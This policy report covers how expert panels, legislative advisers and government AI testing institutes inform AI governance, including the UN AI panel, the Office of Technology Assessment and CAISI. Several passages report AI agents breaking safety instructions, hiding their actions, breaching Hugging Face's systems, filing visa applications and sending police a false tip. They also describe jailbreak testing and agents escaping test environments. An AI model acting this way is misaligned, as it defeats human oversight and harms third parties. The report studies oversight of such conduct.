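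In the last step, government delegates go through the summary for policymakers line by line with the authors present. They work by consensus, so a few determined countries can hold up a sentence for hours. In Madrid in 1995, delegates from Saudi Arabia and Kuwait resisted a statement that people were affecting the climate. The delegates eventually agreed that the balance of evidence suggested "a discernible human influence on global climate". The authors can refuse wording that contradicts the underlying chapters, which governments do not edit line by line.

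Government approval gives the summary a legitimacy that scientists could not give it alone. A government that has accepted a sentence in front of other governments will find it awkward to dispute it at the next climate negotiation. But governments can also remove material they dislike. In 2014 they cut several figures from the summary on reducing emissions because the figures grouped countries by income, and some governments feared that the groupings would be used against them in treaty talks. The figures stayed in the full report, which far fewer people read.

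The process is also slow. A cycle of reports normally takes five to seven years, and the most recent one to finish took longer. The seventh cycle began in July 2023, and more than two years later governments had not agreed when its main reports should appear. An AI panel that had started a cycle of normal length when OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022 would finish between late 2027 and late 2029.

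Government approval counts for less when an important government leaves the panel. In January 2026 President Trump ordered the United States to withdraw from 66 international bodies, including the IPCC. American scientists can still become authors if another organisation nominates them, but their government no longer takes part in approving the text and will find the conclusions easier to ignore. It still engages with the ozone panel, whose estimates its delegates questioned in July.

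### The International AI Safety Report

The first large international assessment of AI came out of the summit that the British government held at Bletchley Park in November 2023. Governments at the summit backed a report on the state of the science, and Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist and Turing Award winner, chaired it. Britain provided the secretariat, which sits within the AI Security Institute (AISI), the government body that tests frontier models. Thirty countries, the UN, the EU and the OECD each nominated a member of an advisory panel. The panel commented on drafts, but the writers had full control of the text.

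The International AI Safety Report first appeared as an interim version in May 2024. The first full edition, to which 96 experts contributed, followed in January 2025. It covered general-purpose AI and sorted the risks into malicious use, malfunctions and wider social effects such as job losses. It did not recommend policies. On several important questions, including how likely people are to lose control of AI, it set out the disagreement among experts without settling it.

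The first edition was partly out of date before it was published. The writers finished on December 5, 2024, and later that month OpenAI announced that its o3 model had done far better than earlier models on some of the hardest tests of programming and abstract reasoning. Bengio added a note about the results at the front. His team later published two short updates, in October and November 2025, before the next full edition.

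That edition came out in February 2026. More than 100 experts contributed to it, and it focused more narrowly on risks from the most capable AI systems. It found that several developers had released models with extra safeguards in 2025 because their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices make biological weapons. The US government backed the first edition but not the second.

The *Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, first published in May 2025, lists what researchers ought to study: how to assess the risks of an AI system, how to build one that people can trust, and how to monitor and control it once it is in use. More than 100 people from 11 countries, including researchers from American and Chinese institutions, met in Singapore with the support of its government and agreed on the list. Rivals may have been able to sign because it is easier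 to agree that a question deserves study than to agree on the answer. The list is useful to a government that funds research, but it doesn't help much with deciding whether a particular model is too dangerous to release.

### The UN panel

The UN General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in August 2025. More than 2,600 people applied or were nominated, and the Secretary-General recommended 40 of them. The Assembly appointed those 40 in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay voting against. American diplomats called the panel an overreach of the UN's mandate. The panel still includes two Americans, along with two Chinese members, a Russian and an Iranian, because members serve in a personal capacity rather than for their governments.

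The panel is to write an annual report on the opportunities, risks and impacts of AI, along with shorter briefs on new issues. According to the UN's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), both should be relevant to policy without prescribing it, and the UN neither reviews nor approves the findings. The mandate excludes military uses of AI. As at Asilomar, leaving out the subject that states guard most closely makes the experts' work easier, but a government worried about autonomous weapons will need another source of advice.

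The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) published its first report on July 1, 2026, a few days before governments met in Geneva for the first UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The UN (2026) describes the report as preliminary, with a comprehensive one due in 2027. The panel wrote that there is no scientific guarantee that AI agents will follow instructions, and that evidence of cases where they do not is accumulating. It also described how unevenly countries can respond. By its account, the United States has 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers and China has 15%, while most countries lack the expertise to assess a frontier model at all. Those countries therefore have the most to gain from a shared assessment.

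The panel's first brief followed on September 21 and covered how OpenAI's agents breached Hugging Face's systems that summer. Bengio, who co-chairs the panel with the Filipino journalist Maria Ressa, said researchers had long named three conditions for losing control of AI: a misaligned goal, the capability to pursue it and an environment that allows it. He said all three had now occurred together outside a laboratory. The panel thought the immediate lesson was that people had neglected basic cybersecurity. It was more worried that current training methods can lead agents to adopt their own goals, knowingly break safety instructions and hide what they are doing.

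The brief does not predict a severe loss of control, but the panel also refused to treat its uncertainty about the future as evidence that AI systems will remain controllable. This position is sensible, and it leaves a minister with much to decide.

### Who writes, who approves and how long it takes

The bodies differ most in how much power governments have over the authors and the text.

| Assessment | Who appoints the authors | Who approves the text | Time taken |
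|---|---|---|---|
| Ozone science assessment | Co-chairs and a steering group of scientists | The scientists | At least two years |
| IPCC report | An elected bureau, from nominations | Governments, line by line for the summary | Five to seven years for a cycle |
| International AI Safety Report | The chair, with advisers whom countries nominate | The chair and writers | About 15 months for the first full edition, 12 for the second |
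| UN panel on AI | The UN General Assembly | The panel | Less than five months for the first report |
| Singapore Consensus | The conference organisers, who invite participants | The organisers and participants | About two weeks after the 2025 conference |

The UN panel seems designed to get some of the IPCC's legitimacy without its delays. Governments choose the members and then don't interfere in their work. The panel could therefore publish on the Hugging Face breach about two months after it happened, in a still unedited version, while world leaders were gathering in New York.

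Even the ozone scientists, who do not need governments to approve their text, could not have done that in a regular assessment. NOAA, the American oceanic and atmospheric agency, published the timetable for their 2026 edition, which began with a discussion paper in 2024 and allowed for two drafts and several reviews. The assessment could cite only papers that journals had accepted by June 1, 2026. The executive summary has since come out, and NOAA's *Scientific Assessment of Ozone Depletion* (2026) gives the end of the year as the publication date for the main report. An AI assessment on the same timetable would have stopped taking new papers before the breach and come out about five months after it.

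Faster assessments, however, leave less time for outside review. Review by thousands of outsiders catches errors, but not all of them. In 2007 the IPCC published a claim that Himalayan glaciers could disappear by 2035, which had no proper scientific basis, and did not withdraw it until 2010. Forty people working for less than five months will presumably make mistakes too. They plan to update their findings throughout the year, so they can correct mistakes sooner, but a government may already have acted on the first version.

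Bengio also chairs the International AI Safety Report, co-chairs the UN panel and helped to organise the Singapore conference. He is among the most respected scientists in the field and has warned publicly about extreme risks for several years. His involvement probably makes each document more credible to people who share his concerns. But agreement among the three is weaker confirmation than agreement among groups with no leader in common.

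### Whether AI now has a scientific consensus

Rishi Bommasani, lead author of *Advancing science- and evidence-based AI policy*, distinguishes three activities that people tend to treat as one: generating evidence, synthesizing it and forming a consensus. An evaluator that tests whether a model can evade monitoring generates evidence. The International AI Safety Report synthesized evidence by gathering hundreds of such results and explaining how they fit together. Experts form a consensus when they agree on conclusions through a process that others trust. Bommasani argued that AI lacked this last step.

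An accurate synthesis of expert opinion may not help policymakers settle a disagreement. If a report says that some experts expect AI agents to escape human control and others consider this far-fetched, an official who already opposes regulation can cite the second group and a colleague who favours it can cite the first. A consensus statement would make this harder. It might establish, for example, that nearly all experts believe current tests can miss dangerous behaviour, even though they disagree about how often such behaviour will occur.

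The UN panel comes closer to supplying this than anything before it. Its mandate is to document both scientific consensus and disagreement. Its members, who come from every region and from countries that agree on little else, affirmed "broad" agreement with the July report. The claim that safeguards are not keeping pace with capabilities is harder to dismiss as one country's attempt to slow its rivals when a group that includes Chinese, Russian and American scientists accepts it.

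The panel has established what forty people can accept, but the wider field may not follow them. The July report comes with a disclaimer that no member has to endorse every point, so readers cannot assume that all forty stand behind any particular sentence. This is normal for such documents, and the IPCC's authors do not agree on everything either. Reported conflicts of interest among the members could also reduce trust in the panel.

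Consensus among scientists also differs from acceptance by governments, which the IPCC obtains through line-by-line approval. No government has to accept the UN panel's findings, and the United States, which has authority over most of the leading AI companies, voted against the panel's membership. Line-by-line approval would hardly have solved this. The United States might have weakened the text if it had taken part, and if it hadn't, the text would have lacked the approval that matters most.

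On balance, the panel provides a scientific consensus on some facts about today's AI systems, but very little on how they will develop. The comprehensive report in 2027 could extend that consensus if the panel invited comments from the whole field, answered them publicly and gave a level of confidence for each main finding. The panel could do this without government approval, though it would slow the panel's work.

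### From findings to decisions

Bengio and Alondra Nelson, a sociologist who led the White House science office for part of the Biden administration, have pointed to another gap, the lack of an international body that sets out what governments could do about AI risks. Somebody needs to do this even if experts agree about a risk. The reports cover only the evidence because their sponsors wanted them to stay out of politics.

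The older panels also compare policy options, without telling governments which to choose. One of the IPCC's three working groups compares ways to cut emissions and estimates what each would cost and achieve. The ozone technology panel lists the alternatives to each chemical. An equivalent panel for AI might compare three responses to agents that break out of a test environment: a duty to report every escape, outside inspection of the environments, and a licence for anyone who tests the most capable agents. For each, it would estimate the cost, name who could enforce it, and explain what happened when another industry tried something similar.

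The UN panel took a first step towards setting out policy options in September, when it reviewed how aviation, medicine and cybersecurity use incident reporting, independent scrutiny and layered safeguards. It warned that these measures might not be enough for more capable agents. Going further would be risky because a list of options is never quite neutral. Companies would fight over which options it included, and a panel that had kept its credibility by describing evidence could lose it if it seemed to favour a policy. Giving the options to a separate group, as the IPCC does, would partly protect the scientists who assess the evidence.

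The route from a report to a decision is also much longer for AI. Ozone experts report to a meeting that can change binding limits, so it's possible to compare the date they called feasible with the date governments adopted. Climate assessments have also sometimes had a direct effect. After the IPCC's 2018 report on limiting warming to 1.5°C, the British government asked its climate advisers to reconsider the national target, and in 2019 Parliament changed the law to require net-zero emissions by 2050.

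The International AI Safety Report came out shortly before summits whose declarations were not binding. The UN panel reports to a dialogue at which governments discuss AI but cannot adopt binding rules. The influence that is easiest to document is on other experts rather than on public decisions, since the organisers of the 2025 Singapore conference built on the International AI Safety Report. Any effect on officials would mostly be a change in how they think about a risk.

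This is partly because the UN panel's first report is only five months old, and few legislatures could pass a law in that time. But the ozone treaty obliged governments to convene experts, hear their findings and reconsider the limits on a fixed schedule, and no government has yet accepted a similar duty for AI.

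## Technical advisers for legislators and ministers

A technical adviser close at hand can help a legislator decide how to vote on a particular clause next week, which a panel's report rarely does. The best-known body of such advisers was the US Office of Technology Assessment (OTA), which advised Congress for about two decades until Congress closed it in 1995. People have tried repeatedly to bring it back.

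### How the Office of Technology Assessment worked

In the 1960s Congress funded vast scientific programmes but had few experts of its own to judge them. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Office of Technology Assessment* (2020), Senator Edward Bartlett complained in 1963 that committees often relied on the scientists who had conceived a programme and would spend the money. Legislators who learn about frontier models mainly from the companies that build them are in a similar position.

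Congress created the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) in 1972, and it opened in January 1974. Six senators and six representatives sat on its board, split evenly between the parties. Committee chairs requested most of the studies, usually together with the senior member of the other party. The board decided whether a study should go ahead and reviewed reports before their release, so in principle neither party could start or suppress a study alone.

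A typical assessment took one to two years. Staff from several disciplines worked with outside contractors and a panel that included experts and people with a stake in the outcome. The finished report set out several policy options with their advantages and drawbacks, but did not recommend one. Jon Peha, a professor at Carnegie Mellon University, later explained that many members of Congress want a trustworthy account of their choices and don't want to be told what to do.

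OTA was small. Congress capped the agency's staff at 143 employees for its last decade, although contractors brought the total to around 200. Its budget peaked at $21.3 million in 1995, less than 1% of what Congress spent on the legislative branch. It produced about 750 reports and papers in all.

### The study of lie detectors

In March 1983 President Reagan issued a directive that would have let agencies investigating leaks require employees to take polygraph (lie detector) tests. The Defense Department also wanted to use the tests more widely to screen its staff. Representative Jack Brooks, who chaired the House Committee on Government Operations, asked OTA whether polygraphs worked.

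OTA reviewed the existing research and reported that November. It found some evidence that polygraphs did better than chance in criminal investigations, but very little that they worked for screening. Screening is harder because so few of the people tested are guilty. Suppose 1,000 employees are tested, one of them is leaking secrets, and the test is right 95% of the time. It will probably catch the leaker, but it will also flag about 50 innocent people.

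The House Committee on Government Operations devoted a section of its 1983 report to the study. The White House suspended the leak-investigation plan in early 1984. In 1988, Congress banned most private employers from using lie detectors.

OTA probably deserves some of the credit. But unions and civil liberties groups had campaigned against lie detectors for years, and Congress disliked Reagan's directive for other reasons too, including its lifelong censorship of officials' writings. The 1988 law also exempted the federal government, and OTA had mainly studied federal use of polygraphs.

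OTA reports only occasionally had a clear and identifiable impact, according to *Can the Office of Technology Assessment Be Privatized*, a 1995 commentary in The Scientist. OTA's defenders pointed to more diffuse benefits. Amo Houghton, the Republican who chaired its board in its last year, said that one study of climate change had helped Congress evaluate more than 131 pieces of legislation.

### Why Congress closed it

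Critics complained most often that OTA was too slow. A Congress lasts two years, so a study that took 18 months could easily arrive after the vote. Robert Walker, who chaired the House science committee in 1995, later said that this happened too often.

Some Republicans also thought OTA was biased. In 1984 it published a sceptical paper on Reagan's plan for a shield against ballistic missiles. The Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, accused OTA of putting politics ahead of analysis. Three outside reviewers praised the paper, but OTA's director had chosen them, and Heritage considered them unsympathetic to missile defence. OTA had made no recommendation, but that didn't protect it, because finding that a weapon won't work is still an argument against buying it.

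Republicans won both houses in November 1994 on a promise to shrink the government, and closing one of Congress's own agencies, the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA), was an easy way to show they meant it. Ron Packard, who led the House subcommittee responsible for the budget, admitted that OTA had done a good job but said other agencies could do the same work. The House voted to move OTA's functions to the Library of Congress. The Senate's appropriations committee disagreed, and negotiators from the two chambers settled on closing OTA, which shut on September 29, 1995.

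An encyclopedia entry, *Office of Technology Assessment*, argues that OTA's neutrality made it hard to defend, because an agency that only supplied information looked replaceable. That is plausible, but the balanced board did win loyalty, and Republican members such as Houghton and Orrin Hatch fought for OTA alongside Democrats, according to its last *Annual Report to the Congress* (1996). However, only twelve of the 535 members of Congress sat on the board at any time, and most of the others had much less reason to care.

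### What replaced it, and the British version

Congress gradually gave some of the work to the Government Accountability Office (GAO), its auditor. GAO produced 16 technology assessments between 2002 and 2019, whereas OTA issued 61 reports and papers in its final year alone, as it rushed to finish before it closed. In 2019 GAO set up a dedicated science and technology unit and planned to expand it from 49 analysts to 140. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Fact Sheet* puts GAO's total staff at 3,250, and a unit inside an agency of that size is also a less tempting target for cuts than a small office with its own line in the budget.

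Congress never repealed the law that created OTA, so it could revive the office by funding it and appointing a board. The House approved $6 million for this in 2019, but the final budget did not include the money.

Britain's Parliamentary Office of Science and Technology (POST), founded in 1989, borrowed the idea of a neutral office and made it much smaller and faster. Its main product is the POSTnote, a briefing of about four pages that staff write after reading the research and interviewing experts. Doctoral students who spend around three months there do much of the writing. POST and its board, which includes outside scientists as well as members of both houses, choose most topics themselves, so it can brief members before a committee asks.

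A POSTnote can reach a member in time for a debate, but it cannot include original analysis like OTA's work on missile defence. For AI, the short format is probably the better default, since a two-year study of frontier models would describe systems that companies had already replaced. Some questions, such as how to inspect a data centre, change slowly enough to justify a long study.

### Whether officials use research

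These histories cannot show whether officials would have decided differently without advice. Hjort, Moreira and colleagues tested this in two experiments with officials from 2,150 Brazilian municipalities (*How Research Affects Policy*, 2021).

In the first, 764 officials, most of them mayors, guessed how much a programme for young children would raise test scores in their own town. They could then learn what a real study had found by giving up tickets in a lottery for a trip to the United States. On average they gave up tickets worth about $36. Most changed their estimates after seeing the result, though about a quarter did not. They trusted larger studies more, but not by enough. A study in Colombia had about eleven times as many participants as one in Jamaica, so on simple statistical assumptions it deserved about eleven times the weight relative to what officials already believed, but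 they gave it only 1.8 times the weight.

The second experiment measured what governments did. At a convention for 1,818 mayors, the researchers invited a random 881 to a 45-minute session on letters that remind people to pay their taxes. The letters are cheap, and good trials had shown that they work. The session drew 37.9% of the invited mayors. When surveyors telephoned the town halls 15 to 24 months later, 32% of the municipalities whose mayors had not been invited were using reminders. Attending the session raised the likelihood that a municipality used them by about 10 percentage points.

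This is unusually direct evidence that research can change policy, but the estimate is imprecise. Its standard error is 5.3 points, so the true effect could plausibly be anywhere from about zero to 20 points. The session may also have worked by reminding mayors that such letters exist, and a recommendation without the research might have done as well.

DellaVigna, Kim and Linos (2023), in *Bottlenecks for Evidence Adoption*, studied officials who had helped to produce the evidence. Between 2015 and 2019, 30 US cities ran 73 randomised trials with the Behavioural Insights Team, which applies behavioural science to government. City staff and researchers together designed changes to letters, emails and similar messages, for example to get more people to pay their bills on time. When the researchers later asked every department whether it had kept the new version, only 27% of the changes were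 still in use.

The strength of the evidence made surprisingly little difference. Cities adopted 30% of the changes that had a statistically significant benefit and 25% of those that appeared to backfire. What mattered far more was whether the city already sent the message before the trial:

| | Trials | Share adopted |
|---|---|---|
| City already sent a similar message | 21 | 67% |
| City created the message for the trial | 52 | 12% |

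A city that already posted notices about unpaid fines only had to change the wording, but one that had created a text message for the trial needed somebody to decide to send it again, and usually nobody did. DellaVigna and colleagues attribute this to organisational inertia. When they asked city employees what would help, prioritisation by their leaders ranked near the top and stronger evidence near the bottom.

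The 27% figure is a poor guide to AI policy. The changes were cheap and had no organised opposition, and the cities had cleared the legal and political obstacles before each trial began. A rule that delays the release of a frontier model could cost a company a large amount of money, and the evidence for it will be weaker than evidence from a randomised trial. However, political leaders now give AI far more attention than they gave the wording of letters about parking fines.

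The finding about existing routines probably carries over better. Advisers who want hospitals to report errors by AI agents would do well to start by adding a question to a form that hospitals already fill in. A new reporting agency might work better in the long run, but it would need money and staff every year, even after the people who proposed it had moved on.

### Researchers in congressional offices

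Technical fellowships place researchers in a legislator's office or an agency, typically for a year or two, and an outside organisation usually pays. The American Association for the Advancement of Science has sent scientists to Congress this way since 1973, and OTA hosted 71 fellows of its own. Newer programmes, such as TechCongress and the Horizon Fellowship, recruit people who understand AI.

A fellow does the same work as other staff but has technical knowledge that few of them have. Suppose a senator's draft bill covers any model that scores above a certain level after pretraining. A fellow who had trained models would see at once that Kaplan's objection about reinforcement learning applied, and could fix the definition before the senator introduced the bill. She could also call a former colleague to check a company's claim that sounded wrong.

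It is difficult to tell how much technical advisers achieve, because good staff work is mostly invisible and the senator takes the credit. Fellows also leave just as they become useful, unless the office hires them. In the American trials, cities adopted 33% of the changes when the employee who had worked on the trial was still there and 19% when that person had left, a modest difference that may be due to chance. A fellowship programme with more requests than fellows could choose offices by lottery, then compare the bills of offices that received a fellow with the bills of those that did not.

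### The Senate's closed forums

Between September and December 2023, Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, and three colleagues from both parties held nine "AI Insight Forums" to educate the whole Senate about AI. More than 150 guests attended in all. Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and Sam Altman came to the first, along with union leaders and civil rights advocates. The organisers kept reporters out so that people would speak frankly. Senator Elizabeth Warren objected that the public should be able to hear what technology executives told senators. Senators in the room also could not freely question the guests.

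The four organisers published a roadmap in May 2024. It called for at least $32 billion a year in federal spending on non-military AI research and left most of the hard questions about regulation to committees. The Congress then in session ended in January 2025 without passing a broad AI law. The forums were more like hearings than joint work, since most guests came once and did not help write the roadmap.

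### The presidential advisers' report

The latest American request for technical advice came from the executive branch. On October 15, 2026, the White House's AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force, agreed to commission a report on AI risks from the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology. Gold (2026), in *White House's AI task force gets to work*, lists its three subjects:

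- cybersecurity and the protection of critical infrastructure
- biosecurity and dual-use applications, meaning those that can serve both peaceful and harmful ends
- model control and accountability

The task force has until February 12, 2027, 120 days from that meeting, to work out how the government should handle AI. The advisers presumably have to finish their report before then if it is to influence the task force's conclusions. On November 8, ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House* (2026) carried a White House statement that Trump had commissioned the report. The council had published no findings by early December.

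The council differs from OTA in almost every respect. The president appoints its members, and no rule requires a balance between parties. Its job is to advise him and to recommend ways of strengthening American leadership in science and technology, according to the White House's *President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology* (2026). Members who conclude that some AI development should slow down may find that hard to reconcile with the second task. But the council's report should at least arrive on time and go to officials who asked for it and have a decision to make.

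Task force officials could act on some kinds of advice quickly. They are already building a system for companies to report incidents, and could add another kind of failure to the list if the advisers recommended it. But the task force has no statutory authority (Stan 2026, *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force*), so a licence for frontier models would almost certainly need an act of Congress. No new laws or rules were discussed at the task force's first meeting, according to a Bloomberg report cited in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan 2026).

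## Government institutes that test AI models with the companies

Advisers can pass on only what is already known, and what is known about an unreleased AI model usually comes from the company that trained it. Britain and the United States have therefore set up institutes to test models alongside the companies. The best precedent for this joint work is in American aviation, where in the late 1990s airlines, aircraft makers and the regulator began to pool what they knew about accidents.

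### How airlines and their regulator pooled data

Two airliner crashes killed 340 people in the United States in 1996. A White House commission led by Vice President Al Gore then called for an 80% cut in the rate of fatal accidents within ten years, and the Commercial Aviation Safety Team formed to pursue that goal. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) and the industry jointly chaired the team, whose members included airlines, manufacturers, pilots' unions and NASA.

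The team's analysts began by studying past accidents one type at a time, such as crashes in which the crew flew a working aircraft into a mountain, and listed what had gone wrong in each. They then scored possible remedies by how many of those accidents each would probably have prevented and how practical it was. One remedy was a device that compares the aircraft's position with a digital map of the terrain and warns the pilots. Large airlines had begun to install it voluntarily, and in 2000 the FAA required most airliners to have it by 2005.

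Later the team also studied ordinary flights. Since 2007 airlines have sent flight-recorder data and pilots' own reports of mistakes to a shared system run by MITRE, a nonprofit research organisation. One airline might get two odd terrain warnings a year on the approach to one airport and dismiss them. If ten airlines each get two, the shared system holds twenty warnings from the same spot, and someone can examine the route before an aircraft crashes there.

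The FAA reports that fatality risk on American commercial flights fell by 83% between 1998 and 2008. It credits the team along with new aircraft, new regulations and other work, so nobody knows how much of the fall was due to pooling data. Flying also became safer in other rich countries over the same period.

Airlines shared embarrassing data partly because the law protected them. A 1996 statute allowed the FAA to withhold voluntarily submitted safety information from the public. A 2001 rule generally barred the agency from using an airline's routine flight data to punish the airline or its pilots, except for criminal or deliberate acts.

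The FAA could also fine airlines, order repairs and ground aircraft. In 1996 it made the airline ValuJet stop flying for more than three months after a crash. A separate agency, the National Transportation Safety Board, investigated every fatal accident and published its findings. An airline that reported a near miss could expect lenient treatment, but it could not count on being allowed to ignore the problem.

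Even this arrangement can fail. In January 2025 a military helicopter and an airliner collided near a Washington airport, killing 67 people. The safety board then found that helicopters and airliners had come dangerously close near that airport 85 times in a little over three years. The FAA had the data but had not acted on the pattern.

### How a joint test of an AI model works

Before a test, the company and the institute sign an agreement, often called a memorandum of understanding, on which models the testers will see and how they will protect trade secrets. No American or British law requires a company to sign one.

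The company then gives testers access to the model, at a minimum letting them send it questions and tasks as a customer would. Testers learn more from a version without its usual safeguards, because safeguards can make a model refuse a question about a toxin that it could otherwise answer. Some companies also let testers read the model's written reasoning or internal documents about its safeguards. Companies rarely share the model's weights.

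The American centre focuses on cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks. In a typical hacking test, testers give the model a closed copy of a computer network with planted weaknesses and record how far it gets. For biology, specialists may ask it to troubleshoot a failed laboratory procedure, a skill that normally takes years of experience. Testers also attack the model's safeguards by looking for a jailbreak, a way of phrasing requests that gets the model to give help it should refuse.

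The institute reports its findings privately to the developer, which decides what to do about them. The public may learn the results from a summary in the developer's release documents or from a report by the institute. In December 2024, for example, about two weeks after OpenAI released o1, the American and British institutes reported that it had solved 45% of a set of 40 public hacking challenges. The best of the models they compared it with had solved 35%.

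Testing has led companies to fix flaws. NIST's *CAISI Works with OpenAI and Anthropic to Promote Secure AI Innovation* (September 2025) reported that both companies had described specific security improvements they made as a result of research and testing by the American centre and its British counterpart. OpenAI wrote that it had fixed one flaw, in a product that operates a computer for the user, within one business day of hearing about it.

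This is about as good as evidence for joint testing gets, because the testers found a flaw the company had missed and the company changed its product. OpenAI's own staff or a friendly outside hacker might have found the flaw a month later, before any criminal did, but a government test that gets a flaw fixed a month sooner is still useful if many people are using the product.

### The American centre and its three names

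The US government founded the AI Safety Institute in late 2023, under President Biden. It belongs to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the part of the Commerce Department that develops measurements and technical standards. In August 2024, the institute signed its first agreements, which gave it access to major new models from OpenAI and Anthropic before and after release.

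In June 2025 the Trump administration renamed the U.S. AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* complained that people had used censorship and regulation "under the guise of national security", and told the centre to oppose "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology by foreign governments. But the centre kept its voluntary agreements and its tests for dangerous abilities. These tasks can conflict, because a report that an American model is dangerous would give foreign governments a reason to regulate it.

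The testing programme nevertheless grew. In May 2026 the centre signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety*. OpenAI and Anthropic had renegotiated their earlier agreements to match the new administration's priorities. Five of the largest American developers had agreed to let the government test models before release.

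In April the centre's new director, the former Anthropic employee Collin Burns, lost the job within days. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST has been acting director since. That autumn the centre became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), in line with Trump's order that agencies replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence".

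The centre also stopped publishing its research. ABC News reported that members of Congress began asking in August why its reports on AI safety had suddenly stopped. The centre's page, NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, lists an assessment of GLM-5.2, a model that the Chinese company Z.ai released on June 16, 2026. So the halt either began after that assessment or did not apply to Chinese models. Either way, the public has lost an independent source of information about the American models that concern it most.

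### Moving the testers closer to the White House

The administration has meanwhile brought the centre closer to the White House. Two former officials told the Associated Press (via ABC News) that the centre's staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) cited a report in The Information that three senior CAISI officials would move to the White House. They would report to Michael Kratsios, who runs the Office of Science and Technology Policy, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director.

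Critics fear that political staff will soften or suppress findings that embarrass AI companies. The Associated Press contrasts CAISI with the federal agency that crash-tests cars, publishes the data and sets national safety standards. Because that data is public, a carmaker with allies in the White House would find it hard to hide a bad result.

There are, however, reasonable arguments for moving the centre's leaders closer to AI decisions. A White House official told The Information that poor coordination with the Commerce Department had shown the need for this. If a tester in a standards agency discovers that a model can break into hospital networks, the national cyber director can warn the hospitals that afternoon. The move could also bring more money to the centre, which receives only $10 million a year, and more attention from leaders, which city employees in the American trials ranked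 above stronger evidence.

Most of these benefits depend on the White House getting results quickly, but none requires it to control whether anyone else sees them. Congress could give the director a fixed term and require the centre to publish an unclassified summary of each test after, say, 60 days. The national cyber director would still get urgent warnings, and readers could later see whether the government had acted on them.

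### The June 2026 order and its secret threshold

On June 2, 2026, Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which created a second route for testing models before release. He had declined to sign a very similar version less than two weeks earlier because he worried it would stifle innovation. According to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, the only substantive change was a cut in the government's early access from 90 days to 30.

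The order concerns hacking. The Treasury, the National Security Agency and the government's civilian cybersecurity agency design classified tests and set a threshold of ability. A model that crosses that threshold becomes a "covered frontier model". Its developer may then give the government access to the model for up to 30 days, and selected "trusted partners" may also get the model before the public does.

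The purpose is mainly to give defenders a head start. If a new model can find unknown flaws in banks' software, the banks would want to use it to repair those flaws before criminals can use it too. That explains why the order could offer a month of access without any power to stop a release. WilmerHale's *New Executive Order Addressing Early Government Access to Frontier AI Models* explains that developers keep control over the release date, and that the order creates no licence, compulsory safety test or government veto.

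A head start helps much less against other dangers. A hospital can patch its computers in 30 days, but nobody can immunize the public against a new pathogen in that time. The order's threshold is also based only on hacking ability. A model with ordinary hacking ability that was unusually helpful to someone making a biological weapon would fall outside the order, and the government would depend on CAISI's separate agreements to catch it.

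Keeping the threshold secret has some justification, because attackers would learn from published tests which abilities worry the security agencies, and companies could train their models to score just below the threshold. But Davis Wright Tremaine points out that the government could widen or narrow its reviews without telling the public. When a company releases a model without a review, outsiders cannot tell whether the model fell below the threshold or the company declined to take part.

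The White House completed the testing framework by its August deadline, according to *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026). CBS News reported that the White House had not published the framework by September. Academics therefore cannot check whether the tests miss an important kind of attack, and the agencies do not benefit from their criticism.

### The White House accord and the task force

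On September 29, 2026, Google, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with Trump. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of checks that companies with frontier models should have:

- Internal controls monitor what a model can do and whether it behaves as intended, during training and after release.
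- An internal team checks that those controls work and that the company fixes the problems they reveal.
- An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the controls again.
- An independent committee of the company's board receives reports from all of them and makes sure that the company acts.

The structure resembles how banks check their own risk controls. It would be an improvement at a company where the people who test a model report to the people who want to sell it. But the accord gives the government no role in any of the four layers, and its effectiveness depends heavily on who chooses and pays the auditor, which is why some people have proposed independent assessors.

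The accord creates no new legal duties, though it allows that laws or regulations may eventually make sense. Trump called it "morally binding" and told the companies to police themselves. Basu (2026) reports in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that Dario Amodei signed the accord but called it only "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks wrote that the companies were now "accepting responsibility" for safety.

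Five days later Trump named the leaders of the Super Intelligence Force, the task force that has since commissioned the science advisers' report. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs the task force. The other leaders come from the Federal Trade Commission, the Pentagon and the government's personnel office, and the group answers to Trump and his chief of staff, according to the Associated Press' *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). Clayton and Cairncross run a working group on the accord, Stan reports. By early November the administration had not explained how it would check whether companies were keeping their promises.

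The task force soon went further than the accord. On October 9 Anthropic disclosed that its models had misused outside systems. One test model had submitted 20 visa applications through the State Department's public website, none of which the department processed. An Anthropic model had also sent police in Philadelphia a false tip about a murder. The task force responded that all AI companies must immediately report incidents involving their models and repair any harm, and that this was "not optional". Curi, Caputo and Fried (2026) noted in *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate* that the statement specified no penalties or means of enforcement.

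Incident reports could fill a large gap in pre-deployment testing. Government testers usually see a model shortly before release, after the company has been running it for weeks or months. The model that applied for visas was still in testing, as were the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July. Government access a month before public release would have come too late to prevent either incident.

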